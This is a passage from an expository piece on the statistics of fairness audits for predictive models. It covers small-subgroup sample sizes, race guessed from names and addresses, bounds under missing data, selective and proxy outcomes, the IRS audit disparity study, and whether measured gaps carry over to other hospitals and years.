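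The paper also simulates how often a test would detect a real gap. Its simulated model catches 85% of cases in a large reference group and 70% in some small subgroups, a gap of 15 points. The test detected this gap in about 9% of runs when a subgroup had about 5 real cases, 52% when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120. The rate with 5 cases is only slightly above the 5% expected from false alarms alone. The sample-size formula agrees fairly well with these results, requiring about 73 cases in the subgroup for 80% power when the other group is very large.

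A score of zero can therefore hide a serious failure in a small subgroup. The paper also uses such a test during model training, so that training corrects well-supported gaps and mostly leaves the others alone. This avoids making a model worse to fix gaps that are only noise, but it also leaves many real gaps in small subgroups uncorrected. The paper acknowledges this and advises auditors to treat such subgroups as unresolved.

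### Borrowing data from other subgroups

Collecting more cases is the most reliable way to measure a small subgroup, but sometimes no more exist. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used a test set of hospital records from 5,000 diabetes patients, including 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 subgroups defined by race, age and sex, nearly half had fewer than 25 people.

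The method estimates each subgroup's rate with a regression that includes an effect for each race, age band and sex, and for each combination of these. A penalty pulls all the effects towards zero. Without it, each subgroup's estimate would be its own measured rate, while a very large penalty would give every subgroup the same rate. The method picks the penalty between these extremes that gives the best predictions on data not used to fit the regression. The estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 then also draws on data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80.

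This is the same pull towards the average that pollsters use, with the same danger of hiding a failure. The reason for accepting it is that the typical size of an error has two parts:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose the model catches 60% of cases in a subgroup with six cases, and 75% elsewhere. The subgroup's measured rate is unbiased but typically off by 20 points. An estimate halfway between that rate and 75% is biased by 7.5 points, but its random error is only 10 points, so it is typically off by 12.5. It is the more accurate estimate, but on average it makes the 15-point gap look half as large.

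Herlihy and colleagues found that their estimates were much more accurate than those from estimating each subgroup separately, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. Their confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and contained the true values about as often as they should. Narrowing an interval by 20% would otherwise take about 56% more data, but an estimate for six women is still far less precise than one for 620. A rival method produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true values too often.

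In the original measurements, five commercial speech recognition systems made the most errors for Black men and the fewest for white women. When the method was applied to these data, the regression moved both groups' error rates towards the average. The drawback is that this made Black men, the worst-served group, look better served.

An auditor can also overestimate the size of a sample. The speech data included 4,282 recordings but only 105 speakers, and recordings of the same person tend to have similar errors. When Herlihy and colleagues treated every recording as independent, they found an effect for particular combinations of race and sex beyond the separate effects of each. When they used one average per speaker, they could no longer confirm it. A hospital auditor faces the same problem if some patients deteriorate several times in a year, and should count patients rather than episodes.

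### When an audit finds no gap

An auditor who tests 100 cases from each group might find that the model identified 80 in each. The measured gap is zero, but its margin of error is about 11 points, so the true gap could be five or ten points in either direction. The auditor could accurately report detecting no gap but could not conclude that none exists.

*KAISEN* lists three reasons an audit might find no gap: there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small. The output looks the same in all three cases. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences between subgroups in the share of real cases the model missed. The intervals were so wide that they called the test inconclusive rather than claim that the model performed equally well for everyone.

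Comparing audits of different sizes can mislead for the same reason. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reports significant gaps in catch rates for about 61 of 221 subgroups in census data and, on average, for fewer than one in 31 subgroups in German credit data. The census test covered about 40,700 people, and the German test covered 500. Part of the difference may be real, but an audit of 500 people would miss many gaps that an audit of 40,700 would find.

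The number of people needed depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimist, who presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist, who presumes the opposite. They also require the model to meet a minimum standard for every group, rather than perform equally across groups. Suppose the standard is a catch rate of 70%, and the model caught 75 of the 100 group B cases at one clinic. With the 5% error rate they use, the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 82%. The optimist passes the model because the rate may well be above 70%, while the pessimist fails it because the rate may be below. If the model had the same catch rate across all 2,000 group B cases, the lower limit would be 73% and both would pass it.

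Under the optimist's rule, a hospital with little data is less likely to have its model judged unfair, and collecting more data can only make that judgment more likely. The pessimist's rule instead gives the hospital a reason to collect more. Singh and colleagues recommend the optimist's approach for outside auditors, who want to prove that a model is unfair, and note that a company checking its own model may prefer the reverse, which would let it conclude that the model is fair.

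Showing that a gap is small takes even more data than detecting a gap. If the model caught 80% of cases in both groups, the auditor would need about 1,350 cases per group for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval for the gap lies within five percentage points of zero. The clinic with 100 group B cases a year would need about 680 of them, or nearly seven years of records, even if it used all of group A's cases for comparison.

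## When group membership or the true outcome is missing

The sample sizes in the last section assume that the auditor knows every patient's group and whether the patient deteriorated. Many organisations record only one of these, or neither. A larger sample does not help, because the extra records lack the same information.

### Guessing group membership

Most institutions that run fairness audits have incomplete data on characteristics such as race. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), some never collected the data, some have inconsistent records, and some serve people who decline to answer. The law can also limit what data institutions collect. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that American credit card and car loan companies are not allowed to require applicants to state their race, and that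 health plans can ask new members but not existing ones.

Researchers and regulators therefore often guess people's race from their names and addresses. The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with census figures on how many people with a given surname belong to each group, then adjusts for where the person lives. With two groups, the calculation is

$$\text{odds of belonging to B} = \frac{\Pr(B \mid \text{surname})}{\Pr(A \mid \text{surname})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{area} \mid B)}{\Pr(\text{area} \mid A)}$$

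Suppose 20% of people with a patient's surname belong to group B, so the odds that the patient does too are 1 to 4. If 1% of group B but only 0.1% of group A live in the patient's area, the address multiplies those odds by ten, giving 2.5 to 1, or a 71% probability.

An American regulator used such guesses, made with BISG, in a case against the car lender Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). *STRATA* (2025) cites a test on Florida voters, whose race was on file, in which the method was wrong about 15% of the time. It often mistook minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods for white people.

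The calculation assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live, which fails when relatives settle near each other. It also needs a table of surnames by group. The US Census Bureau's table covers only surnames with at least 100 bearers and a few broad groups, and most countries have no such table. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the table with lists of typical names, which a language model can write. A list alone is a poor guide. The one for Asian Americans included "Lee", but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. The method therefore compares where similar names are common with where each group lives, and calculates the probabilities from the match. On American voter files it was about as accurate as BISG, and it also worked for religious sects in Lebanon.

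### How wrong guesses distort a gap

Suppose the hospital network does not record group membership, and the auditor labels every patient as A or B. The labels are right for 98% of group A and 90% of group B, and they are no more likely to be wrong for patients the model missed than for those it caught. Almost 98% of all labels are correct. But group A is so large that the 2% of its members mislabelled as B outnumber the correctly labelled members of group B.

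| Label | Cases from group A | Cases from group B | Caught | Measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96,040 | 200 | 76,982 | 80.0% |
| B | 1,960 | 1,800 | 2,918 | 77.6% |

The measured gap is 2.4 points instead of five, because more than half of the cases labelled B come from group A. In general, with errors of this kind,

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} \times (1 - e_A - e_B)$$

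where $e_A$ is the share of people labelled A who belong to B, and $e_B$ is the share of people labelled B who belong to A. Here they are 0.002 and 0.521. Chasalow and colleagues derive this formula for people who live in the same area, on the assumption that their names are unrelated to the outcome once their group is known.

Inferring people's group from their neighbourhood can exaggerate a disparity when approval rates differ between neighbourhoods. Chen and colleagues imagine two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B. An analyst who labels everyone with the majority group of their neighbourhood finds approval rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points when the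 true gap is 40.

In their second example, the lender favours group B within each neighbourhood but still approves more people in the richer one. The true gap is 10 points and the measured gap is 46.

An analyst can avoid labelling people by counting each person partly in both groups, according to the probabilities. In the first example, everyone in the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 of a person in group B, and the estimated gap is 40 points, which is correct. In the second, the estimate is 18 points, which is closer to the true gap of 10 than the 46 points estimated from labels, but still wrong. This weighting is correct only if neighbours from different groups have the same chance of approval.

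Chen and colleagues then tried both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications that recorded the applicant's stated race, guessing race from neighbourhood alone. Labelling exaggerated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the probability needed to assign a label from 50% to 90% made the exaggeration worse. The share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the Black and Hispanic applicants who kept one lived in the most segregated areas, where lenders approved fewer loans.

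Both kinds of distortion can occur in the same data. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters with the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of their age and sex in their postcode. By reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. By guessed race, which labelled nearly a third of the Black voters white, the difference was $3.42. To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, Xin and colleagues gave every voter the average premium for their reported race and compared the guessed groups. The difference fell to $1.71, so mixing alone hid about a third of the gap. But the labelling errors and the premiums both depended on where people lived, and this widened the measured gap by more than mixing had narrowed it.

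Guessed groups can also look equal when the real ones are not. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves this in general, and Chen's neighbourhoods can illustrate it. Suppose the lender approves 50 of the 100 people in each neighbourhood. In the poorer one it approves all 30 members of group A and 20 from group B, and in the richer one it approves 50 from group A and none from group B. Both guessed groups then have an approval rate of 50%, although the real rates are 80% for group A and 20% for group B.

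### Bounds from names and addresses

Kallus and colleagues explain why no amount of such data can determine the gap. The auditor has two datasets. One lists each person's district and whether the model flagged them, and the other lists each person's district and group. The auditor can therefore count the flagged people and the members of group B in each district, but can't count how many members of group B were flagged.

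These totals still limit the possibilities. If the model flags a share $f$ of a district and group B makes up a share $b$, then

$$\max\left(0, \frac{f + b - 1}{b}\right) \le \text{group B's flag rate} \le \min\left(1, \frac{f}{b}\right)$$

Suppose the model flags 40% of people in a district where 60% belong to group B. Group B's flag rate could be anywhere from zero, if everyone flagged is in group A, to 67% (40/60), if everyone flagged is in group B. If 95% of the district belongs to group B, however, group A can account for at most 5 of the 40 percentage points, so group B's flag rate must lie between 37% (35/95) and 42% (40/95).

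To bound a gap, the auditor needs a place that is as informative about group A as another is about group B. Suppose there are two districts of equal size, and the gap is group B's flag rate minus group A's.

| Group B's share of each district | Share flagged in each | Bounds on the gap (points) | Gap if neighbours have equal rates (points) | Gap if each group has one rate everywhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
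| 95% and 5% | 40% and 22% | 8 to 28 | 16 | 20 |
| 60% and 40% | 40% and 36% | −76 to 76 | 1 | 20 |

The auditor can be sure that the model flags group B more often in the segregated city (first row), but the bounds are nearly useless in the mixed city (second row).

The last two columns each use an assumption that turns the bounds into a single number. One is that the model flags both groups at the same rate within each district, so the gap comes entirely from where people live. Weighting by probabilities makes this assumption, which Kallus and colleagues think is often too unrealistic to rely on. The other is that each group has the same flag rate in both districts, so the districts' overall flag rates differ only because their mix of groups does. In the mixed city, one assumption gives a gap of 1 point and the other gives 20, and both fit the data perfectly.

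*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) applies the second idea to surnames. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. This is more believable than assuming that place doesn't matter, but it would fail if, say, an employer treated applicants differently based on how foreign their names sounded. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) considers what to do when using addresses causes problems. One option is to guess race from the surname alone, which makes the estimates less precise.

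Kallus and colleagues computed their bounds for two real datasets in which they knew everyone's race. For 14,903 mortgage applications, with county and income as clues to race, the bounds on the gaps in approval rates were wide and always included zero. The other dataset covered 4,891 patients taking warfarin, an anti-clotting drug whose correct dose varies greatly. An algorithm predicted who needed a high dose. Two genes that affect the dose also differ in frequency between ethnic groups, so they were strong clues to both race and outcome. The bounds showed that the algorithm recognised the need for a high dose less often in Asian patients than in others, but even with these clues they did not show whether it worked better for white or for Black patients.

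### Racial gaps in American tax audits

Bounds were more useful in a study of the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not record taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected 780,627 for an ordinary audit. The study used first names, surnames and addresses to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black.

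The bounds of Kallus and colleagues could not show whether Black taxpayers faced more audits or fewer. So Elzayn and colleagues calculated the gap in two ways that correspond to the last two columns of the table. The first weights each taxpayer by the probability of being Black. The second fits a straight line to audit rates as that probability rises from zero to one, and takes the difference between the two ends. Each method is exactly right only under its own strong assumption, but the true gap must lie between the two results if two weaker conditions hold:

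- Among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are Black have a higher audit rate. Weighting then understates the gap.
- Among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability of being Black have a higher audit rate. The straight line then overstates the gap.

Elzayn and colleagues could not check either condition in the tax data, so they obtained North Carolina voter records, in which people state their race. They tested the conditions on about 1.6 million taxpayers who appeared in both sources, and both conditions held. They got similar results when they repeated the test with voters from six other states.

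| | Black taxpayers audited | Other taxpayers audited | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting (lower bound) | 1.24% | 0.43% | 0.81 | 2.9 |
| Straight line (upper bound) | 1.71% | 0.36% | 1.34 | 4.7 |

So the IRS audited Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of others. Allowing for errors in the name and address data widens the estimated gap in audit rates only to 0.73 to 1.46 percentage points. Among the linked North Carolina taxpayers, whose race was known, the gap was 0.84 points, or 1.28 after weighting them to resemble the country.

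The result is less secure for people who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low incomes. The linked data did not support the second condition for this group, and its true gap in North Carolina was slightly larger than the supposed upper bound. Most of the overall gap arose among people who did claim the credit, and both conditions held for them.

This study relied on linked records, and an auditor can create something similar by asking people which group they belong to. In the hospital example, 3,760 of the patients who deteriorated were labelled B. If the auditor asked them all, 1,800 would say they belong to group B, and the model would have caught 1,350 of these. The other 200 group B cases are among the 96,240 labelled A. The auditor could estimate their number by asking a random sample of the patients labelled A, of whom about 21 in 10,000 would belong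 to group B. Even without knowing whether the model caught any of the 200, the auditor could place group B's catch rate between 1,350 and 1,550 out of 2,000, or 67.5% and 77.5%. Group A's rate is 80%, so the auditor would know that the model catches a smaller share of group B. This assumes that patients answer. If those the model missed are less willing to, the earlier problem of nonresponse returns.

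### Outcomes that depend on a decision

The IRS finds out how much tax someone failed to report only if it audits them. A bank sees whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a court sees whether defendants commit new crimes only if it releases them. This is the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues studied in 2017. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it as the problem of judging a new system with data from the decisions that the system is meant to improve.

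Missing outcomes can hide a gap between groups completely. Suppose a bank wants to know what share of the applicants who would repay a loan receive one. It sees repayments only from people it lent to, so if it counts only the applicants it has seen repay, the share is 100% in every group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the bank can still compare how often it approves each group, since that requires no outcomes. But approval rates alone don't show whether the bank is turning away more good borrowers from one group.

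In a hospital, the problem arises if staff have to test patients to learn whether they have deteriorated. Suppose the model flags 3,000 of the 20,000 patients in group B. Staff test all of them and find 1,500 real cases. They also test 1,700 of the 17,000 unflagged patients, choosing those who look ill, and find 300 more. Nobody tests the other 15,300, of whom 200 have deteriorated. The auditor's estimate of the catch rate depends on what the auditor assumes about these people:

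| Assumption about the 15,300 untested patients | Group B's catch rate |
|---|---|
| None deteriorated | 83% |
| They deteriorated as often as the unflagged patients whom staff tested | 33% |
| They deteriorated no more often than those patients | 33% to 83% |
| No assumption | 9% to 83% |

The true rate is 75%. The first assumption is the one an auditor makes, perhaps without noticing, by using only recorded cases.

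The second assumption is the simplest form of what statisticians call "missing at random". As with weighting, it requires only that tested patients be like untested ones with the same recorded characteristics, so despite the name, staff need not have chosen patients at random. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) explains that selective labels are missing at random if the recorded characteristics account for the selection. Here they do not, because nurses reacted to how patients looked, which nobody recorded. Judges and loan officers may also act on unrecorded information.

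*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops both a single estimate for people who accept "missing at random" and the narrowest possible bounds for people who don't. It also describes work by Rambachan and colleagues on assumptions in between, like the one in the third row. That assumption is the strongest an auditor could reasonably make here. Staff tested the patients who looked worst, so the others were probably healthier, but the records don't show by how much.

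A modest number of random tests would be enough to estimate the catch rate. If staff tested a random tenth of the 15,300 patients, they would find about 20 cases, which implies about 200 in total. The estimated catch rate would then be 75%, plus or minus about three points.

Besides its ordinary audits, the IRS examines a random sample of tax returns in detail. Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 of these returns from 2010 to 2014 to estimate how much tax people had failed to report among those the IRS would not normally have audited. They found that among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit and had underreported their taxes by similar amounts, Black taxpayers still had the higher audit rate. The random audits may also miss some unreported income, though Elzayn and colleagues expect this mainly among the rich.

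Not every organisation can do the same. A bank could lend to a few randomly chosen rejected applicants and treat the losses as the cost of the information, but a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random.

### Outcomes that stand in for other outcomes

An outcome can also be missing when the data seem complete, because the organisation has recorded something else in its place. For example, American health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care, and less money was spent on Black patients at the same level of illness because they had less access to care. Correcting this would have raised the proportion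 of extra-help recipients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An auditor who used cost as the measure of need could have missed the problem, because the algorithm was built to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with signs of illness, such as poorly controlled disease.

The choice of outcome also mattered in the tax study. The IRS's main programme for auditing people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit is meant to find credits they were not entitled to. When Elzayn and colleagues simulated a programme with this aim, it selected Black claimants more often than others. A programme meant to find the most unreported tax of any kind selected them less often, because the largest amounts came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black.

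A substitute outcome can also hide the hospital's gap. Suppose the network counts a patient as having deteriorated only if the patient received intensive care. In group A, 90% of real cases receive it, whether or not the model caught them, so the measured catch rate stays at 80%. In group B, 1,400 of the 1,500 caught patients receive it but only 350 of the 500 missed ones do, because staff recognised their condition too late. The auditor therefore counts 1,750 cases in group B, of which the model caught 1,400, or 80%, and sees no gap between the groups.

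If the auditor learned that 250 of group B's cases had received no intensive care, but not which ones, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 70% (1,400 of 2,000) to 82.5% (1,650 of 2,000). To get a single number, the auditor would have to assume that caught and missed patients are equally likely to receive intensive care, which is true in group A but not in group B.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline objects in pictures, and deliberately damaged some of the reference outlines for one group. When the amount of damage rose from 50% to 75% in a set of celebrity photographs, the gap between groups rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points measured against the correct outlines. Measured against the damaged outlines, it fell from 11.4 to 10.0, so an auditor without the correct outlines would have reported an improvement.

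The other experiment, in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), was about the data used to train models. Having few people from the disadvantaged group in the data had no clear effect on fairness, but wrongly recorded outcomes for that group consistently made the model worse for it. Even when these errors were fairly mild, leaving the group out of the data altogether could be better for its members than including them, so collecting more data with the same errors could do harm.

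*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that ordinary records cannot be used to tell whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased outcome records. It suggests examining a subset of the records more closely, or comparing the recorded outcome with other signs of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. For the hospital, clinicians could review the charts of a random sample from each group, as they would for a ward that kept poor records. The sample has to include patients whom the model never flagged and who never received intensive care, because the missing cases are among them. The clinicians should not see the model's predictions, which may influence their judgments.

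An auditor first has to notice that the recorded outcome is a substitute for the true one. An auditor can't tell from the heading "deteriorated" that a column counts only admissions to intensive care. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that people who publish health data state who chose each outcome and how it was produced, and point out any substitutes, such as cost used in place of need.

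## Whether the people sampled are the people affected

An auditor with complete records of group and outcome still has to decide whose records to count. In the hospital example, the target population has been everyone the network treats in one calendar year. But the network will use the model on next year's patients, and another hospital may buy it to use on its own. The gap could be different for those patients.

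### Choosing whom to count

*The Target Study* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to make this decision explicit. Researchers describe the study they would run if they could enrol anyone they wanted, then imitate it with the records they have. The paper's running example is the difference in blood pressure control between Black and white patients at a large American health system. The researcher has to decide who is eligible, when people enrol, which characteristics the groups should share for a fair comparison, and whose mix of those characteristics both groups should match.

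Suppose some patients deteriorate after their doctor refers them to the network but before it admits them. The model monitors only admitted patients, so it can't flag them. An auditor who starts counting at admission leaves them out, while one who starts at referral counts them as missed cases. Say group A has 2,000 such patients and group B, whose members wait longer, has 400.

| Counting starts at | Caught, group A | Caught, group B | Gap (points) |
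|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 78,400 of 98,000 (80%) | 1,500 of 2,000 (75%) | 5 |
| Referral | 78,400 of 100,000 (78.4%) | 1,500 of 2,400 (62.5%) | 15.9 |

Both gaps are correct. The model's developers can address the first. The second describes how well the network protects everyone doctors refer to it, and most of that gap comes from the waiting list. Jackson and colleagues start follow-up as soon as people enrol, because starting later can miss harm that has already happened. But the auditor must still choose whether to enrol people at referral or at admission.

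The enrolment period can create a gap by itself. Suppose the model catches 85% of cases in both groups in summer and 75% in winter, when the wards are crowded. If half of group A's cases occur in winter but 80% of group B's do, the rates for the year are 80% and 77%, despite there being no gap in either season. Jackson and colleagues would calculate the gap for each short period and then average those gaps, giving each period the same weight in both groups, which gives zero here. Someone could reply that falling ill when the wards are crowded is part of group B's disadvantage, and that an audit shouldn't average it away.

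### Balancing the groups on age

Deciding which characteristics to balance also takes a moral judgment. Jackson and colleagues call the acceptable ones "allowable". When the outcome is a treatment, clinical need is usually allowable, because sicker patients should get more care. When the outcome is health itself, a characteristic is allowable only if its uneven distribution does not contribute to the disadvantaged group's worse results. Age can be allowable, for example, if Black patients are younger on average and blood pressure is harder to control in older people. Their youth then improves the group's overall rate of blood pressure control, which can hide the effect of a disadvantage such as having few pharmacies nearby.

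In the hospital network, half of each group's cases are under 75, so balancing on age would change nothing. Suppose two other hospitals have the same catch rates within each age band as the network, which are 85% for younger patients in both groups, 75% for older patients in group A, and 65% for older patients in group B. Half of group A's cases are again under 75, but group B's age mix differs.

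| Share of group B's cases under 75 | Group B's catch rate | Gap without balancing (points) | Gap if both groups had B's age mix | Gap if both groups had A's age mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second hospital: 20% | 69% | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Third hospital: 80% | 81% | −1 | 2 | 5 |

At the third hospital, the model seems to work slightly better for group B overall, although it works no better for group B than for group A among younger patients and much worse among older ones. Balancing on age reveals this. At the second hospital, balancing makes the gap look smaller. By Jackson and colleagues' rule for health outcomes, the auditor should not balance there, because group B's greater age is one reason for its low catch rate. However, a catch rate measures a tool rather than anyone's health, and an engineer looking for the fault would want to know that it occurs only in patients over 75.

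The last two columns differ only in the standard population, the group whose age mix is applied to both groups. Jackson and colleagues note that using the disadvantaged group as the standard emphasises its experience. Group B then keeps its real catch rate of 69% or 81%, and only group A's rate is hypothetical. They warn that the choice of standard can change the size of a disparity and even its direction. Standardising also requires members of both groups at every age found in the standard population.

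Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighted comparisons alongside ordinary ones. If patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk whichever group they belong to, and the model does not use group membership, then weighting on those characteristics removes any difference in average performance between groups. If a gap remains, one of these assumptions is false or the weights have left out a characteristic that matters.

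### Carrying a gap to another hospital

A hospital considering the model would want to know the gap among its own patients before using it. Researchers call this a problem of transportability. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, define the term as "a license to transfer causal effects" from experiments to a new population in which researchers can only observe. They diagram where the two populations may differ and use the diagrams to determine, before looking at any data, whether the transfer is possible and what researchers would have to measure. Chiolero uses the term more broadly, for how well any finding, including a simple description, informs people about a target population.

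Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, give two conditions under which an auditor can estimate a predictive model's performance in a new place without any outcomes from there. The outcome must depend on patients' recorded characteristics in the same way in the new place as in the original one, and every kind of patient in the new place must have had some chance of appearing in the original data. The auditor can then weight the original results to match the new patients. The characteristics that matter are those that go with larger or smaller errors, called "prediction error modifiers" in the paper.

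Age is such a characteristic in the hospital example. An auditor who has studied only the original network, and who learns that 20% of group B's cases at the second hospital are under 75, can calculate

$$0.2 \times 85\% + 0.8 \times 65\% = 69\%$$

and predict a gap of 11 points there instead of five, assuming that group A's rate stays at 80%.

The prediction would be wrong if the second hospital used older monitors on its geriatric wards and the model caught only 55% of group B's older cases. Group B's rate would then be 61% and the gap 19 points, even with the same age mix. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, point out that without outcomes from the new place, nobody can test whether the outcome depends on patients' characteristics in the same way there. They propose recalculating the model's performance under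 a range of assumed departures from this condition. A crude version would assume that the catch rate for group B's older patients was between 60% and 70%. The gap would then be between seven and 15 points, so the auditor could still predict that the model would serve group B worse, as long as the range was wide enough. In this example it would be too narrow, because it would not include 55%.

Jackson and colleagues face the same difficulty within a single health system if they have blood pressure data only for patients enrolled in an online care-management programme. Weighting these patients to resemble all the system's patients fails if the programme itself helps people control their blood pressure.

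### Measures that carry over and measures that drift

One kind of change leaves the catch rate alone. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider a disease that becomes more common in one group while sick people in that group, and healthy people too, look the same to the model as before. They prove that catch rates and false-alarm rates then stay the same in every group, so a gap in catch rates carries over exactly. The share of people the model flags does not, because

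$$\text{flag rate} = d \times \text{catch rate} + (1 - d) \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

where $d$ is the share of the group that has the disease.

Suppose the hospital's model flags 3,000 of group B's 20,000 patients, and half of these flags are correct. It catches 1,500 of the 2,000 patients who deteriorate (75%) and raises false alarms for 1,500 of the other 18,000 (8.3%). If the share of group B that deteriorates doubles to 20% and these two rates stay the same, the flag rate rises from 15% to 21.7% and the share of flags that are correct rises from 50% to 69%. An auditor who compared flag rates would report a new gap between the groups, although the model worked as before. Asiaee and Aryan also prove that, except in special cases, a useful model that flags both groups equally often before such a change will not do so afterwards.

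Under their assumption, an auditor can infer from a flag rate of 21.7% that 20% of the group deteriorated. But the flag rate would be the same if only 10% had deteriorated and the false-alarm rate had risen to nearly 16%. The auditor can tell these two cases apart only with outcomes from the new place. The assumption also fails at the second hospital, where group B's cases are older than in the network, so the model receives different data about them.

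### Whether random sampling is enough

Chiolero argues that random sampling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding to apply to a target population. The hospital example supports both claims. A perfect random sample of the network's group B cases gives a catch rate of 75%, which is six points too high for the second hospital. A sample with far too many young patients gives the correct 69% if the auditor knows the second hospital's age mix and if the rates within each age band are the same there.

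People who trust random selection can accept that it is not sufficient, because they claim a known error rate only for the list they sampled from. To learn about patients at a second hospital, an auditor could draw another random sample there. This approach works less well for future patients, since nobody can sample next year's patients now.

An auditor can do without a random sample only if they know enough about the second hospital, and Sikorski and colleagues doubt that researchers usually know enough. Their alternative is a sample that matches the population on the relevant causes, but this can fail too. In one of their examples, every variable has the same distribution in the sample and the population, but a treatment works only in the sample because the causes are connected differently. The older monitors on the second hospital's wards would be a difference of this kind.

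Chiolero treats transportability as a matter of degree. The finding that the model does worse for group B's older patients would probably hold in more hospitals than the five-point figure would.

### How far measured gaps have carried over

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used US census surveys to test how gaps change across states and years. They trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and measured the gap between racial groups in how often the models predicted this. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in the other 49, the gap could increase or decrease. Even when they adjusted a model to have no gap in its home state, it could have one elsewhere. Changes over time were much smaller. A model trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its gap hardly changed.

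Ding and colleagues do not settle why gaps were steadier over time than across states. Four years is a short period, and local changes can cancel out in national figures. They also mostly compared flag rates, which would differ between rich and poor states even if the models worked equally well in both.

The gaps in a medical model's accuracy between groups can change greatly from one place to another. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs taken in two US states. On new American cases, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points. The Colombian patients were older, but even among patients of the same age and sex, some conditions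 were more or less common than in the American data. The photographs also differed, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and condition. Weighting the American data by age alone would therefore not have been enough to predict the gap in Colombia.

They also trained a model to predict which patients in a Boston hospital's general intensive care units would stay longer than three days, then tested it in the hospital's cardiac units. The accuracy gap between the sexes rose from 1 to 2.7 points. The largest gap between age groups was about seven points in both places, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse-served groups in the general units and among the better-served groups in the cardiac units. An auditor who compared only the size of this gap would have missed that change.

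The most detailed recent evidence on change over time comes from a study of American veterans. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on nearly 1.6 million operations in total. The gap in accuracy between men and women widened for all three outcomes. The gap between Black and white patients widened for pneumonia but stayed stable for readmission, even though the readmission model became less accurate overall. So a hospital can't tell from overall accuracy alone whether a gap is growing.

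Updating the models did not reliably help. Davis and colleagues recalibrated them whenever their predicted risks drifted too far from actual rates in the whole population. This returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to nearly its original size in the readmission model but had no effect on it in the pneumonia model. Without updates, the gap in the reliability of the pneumonia model's risk estimates narrowed, but only because the estimates became less reliable for men while staying about as good for women. Recalibration improved the estimates more for men than for women, so it kept this gap wider.

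These trends concern accuracy and the reliability of risk estimates, so an auditor can learn little from them about catch rates. In the 2013 data, the pneumonia model's catch rate was 18 points lower for women than for men, but the 95% interval was 1 to 34 points. Even this very large health system had too few cases among women to measure that gap precisely.

### When the model changes the data

All three studies ran models on existing records, so nobody acted on the predictions. A hospital uses a model so that staff will act on its predictions, and their actions change the records that a later auditor sees.

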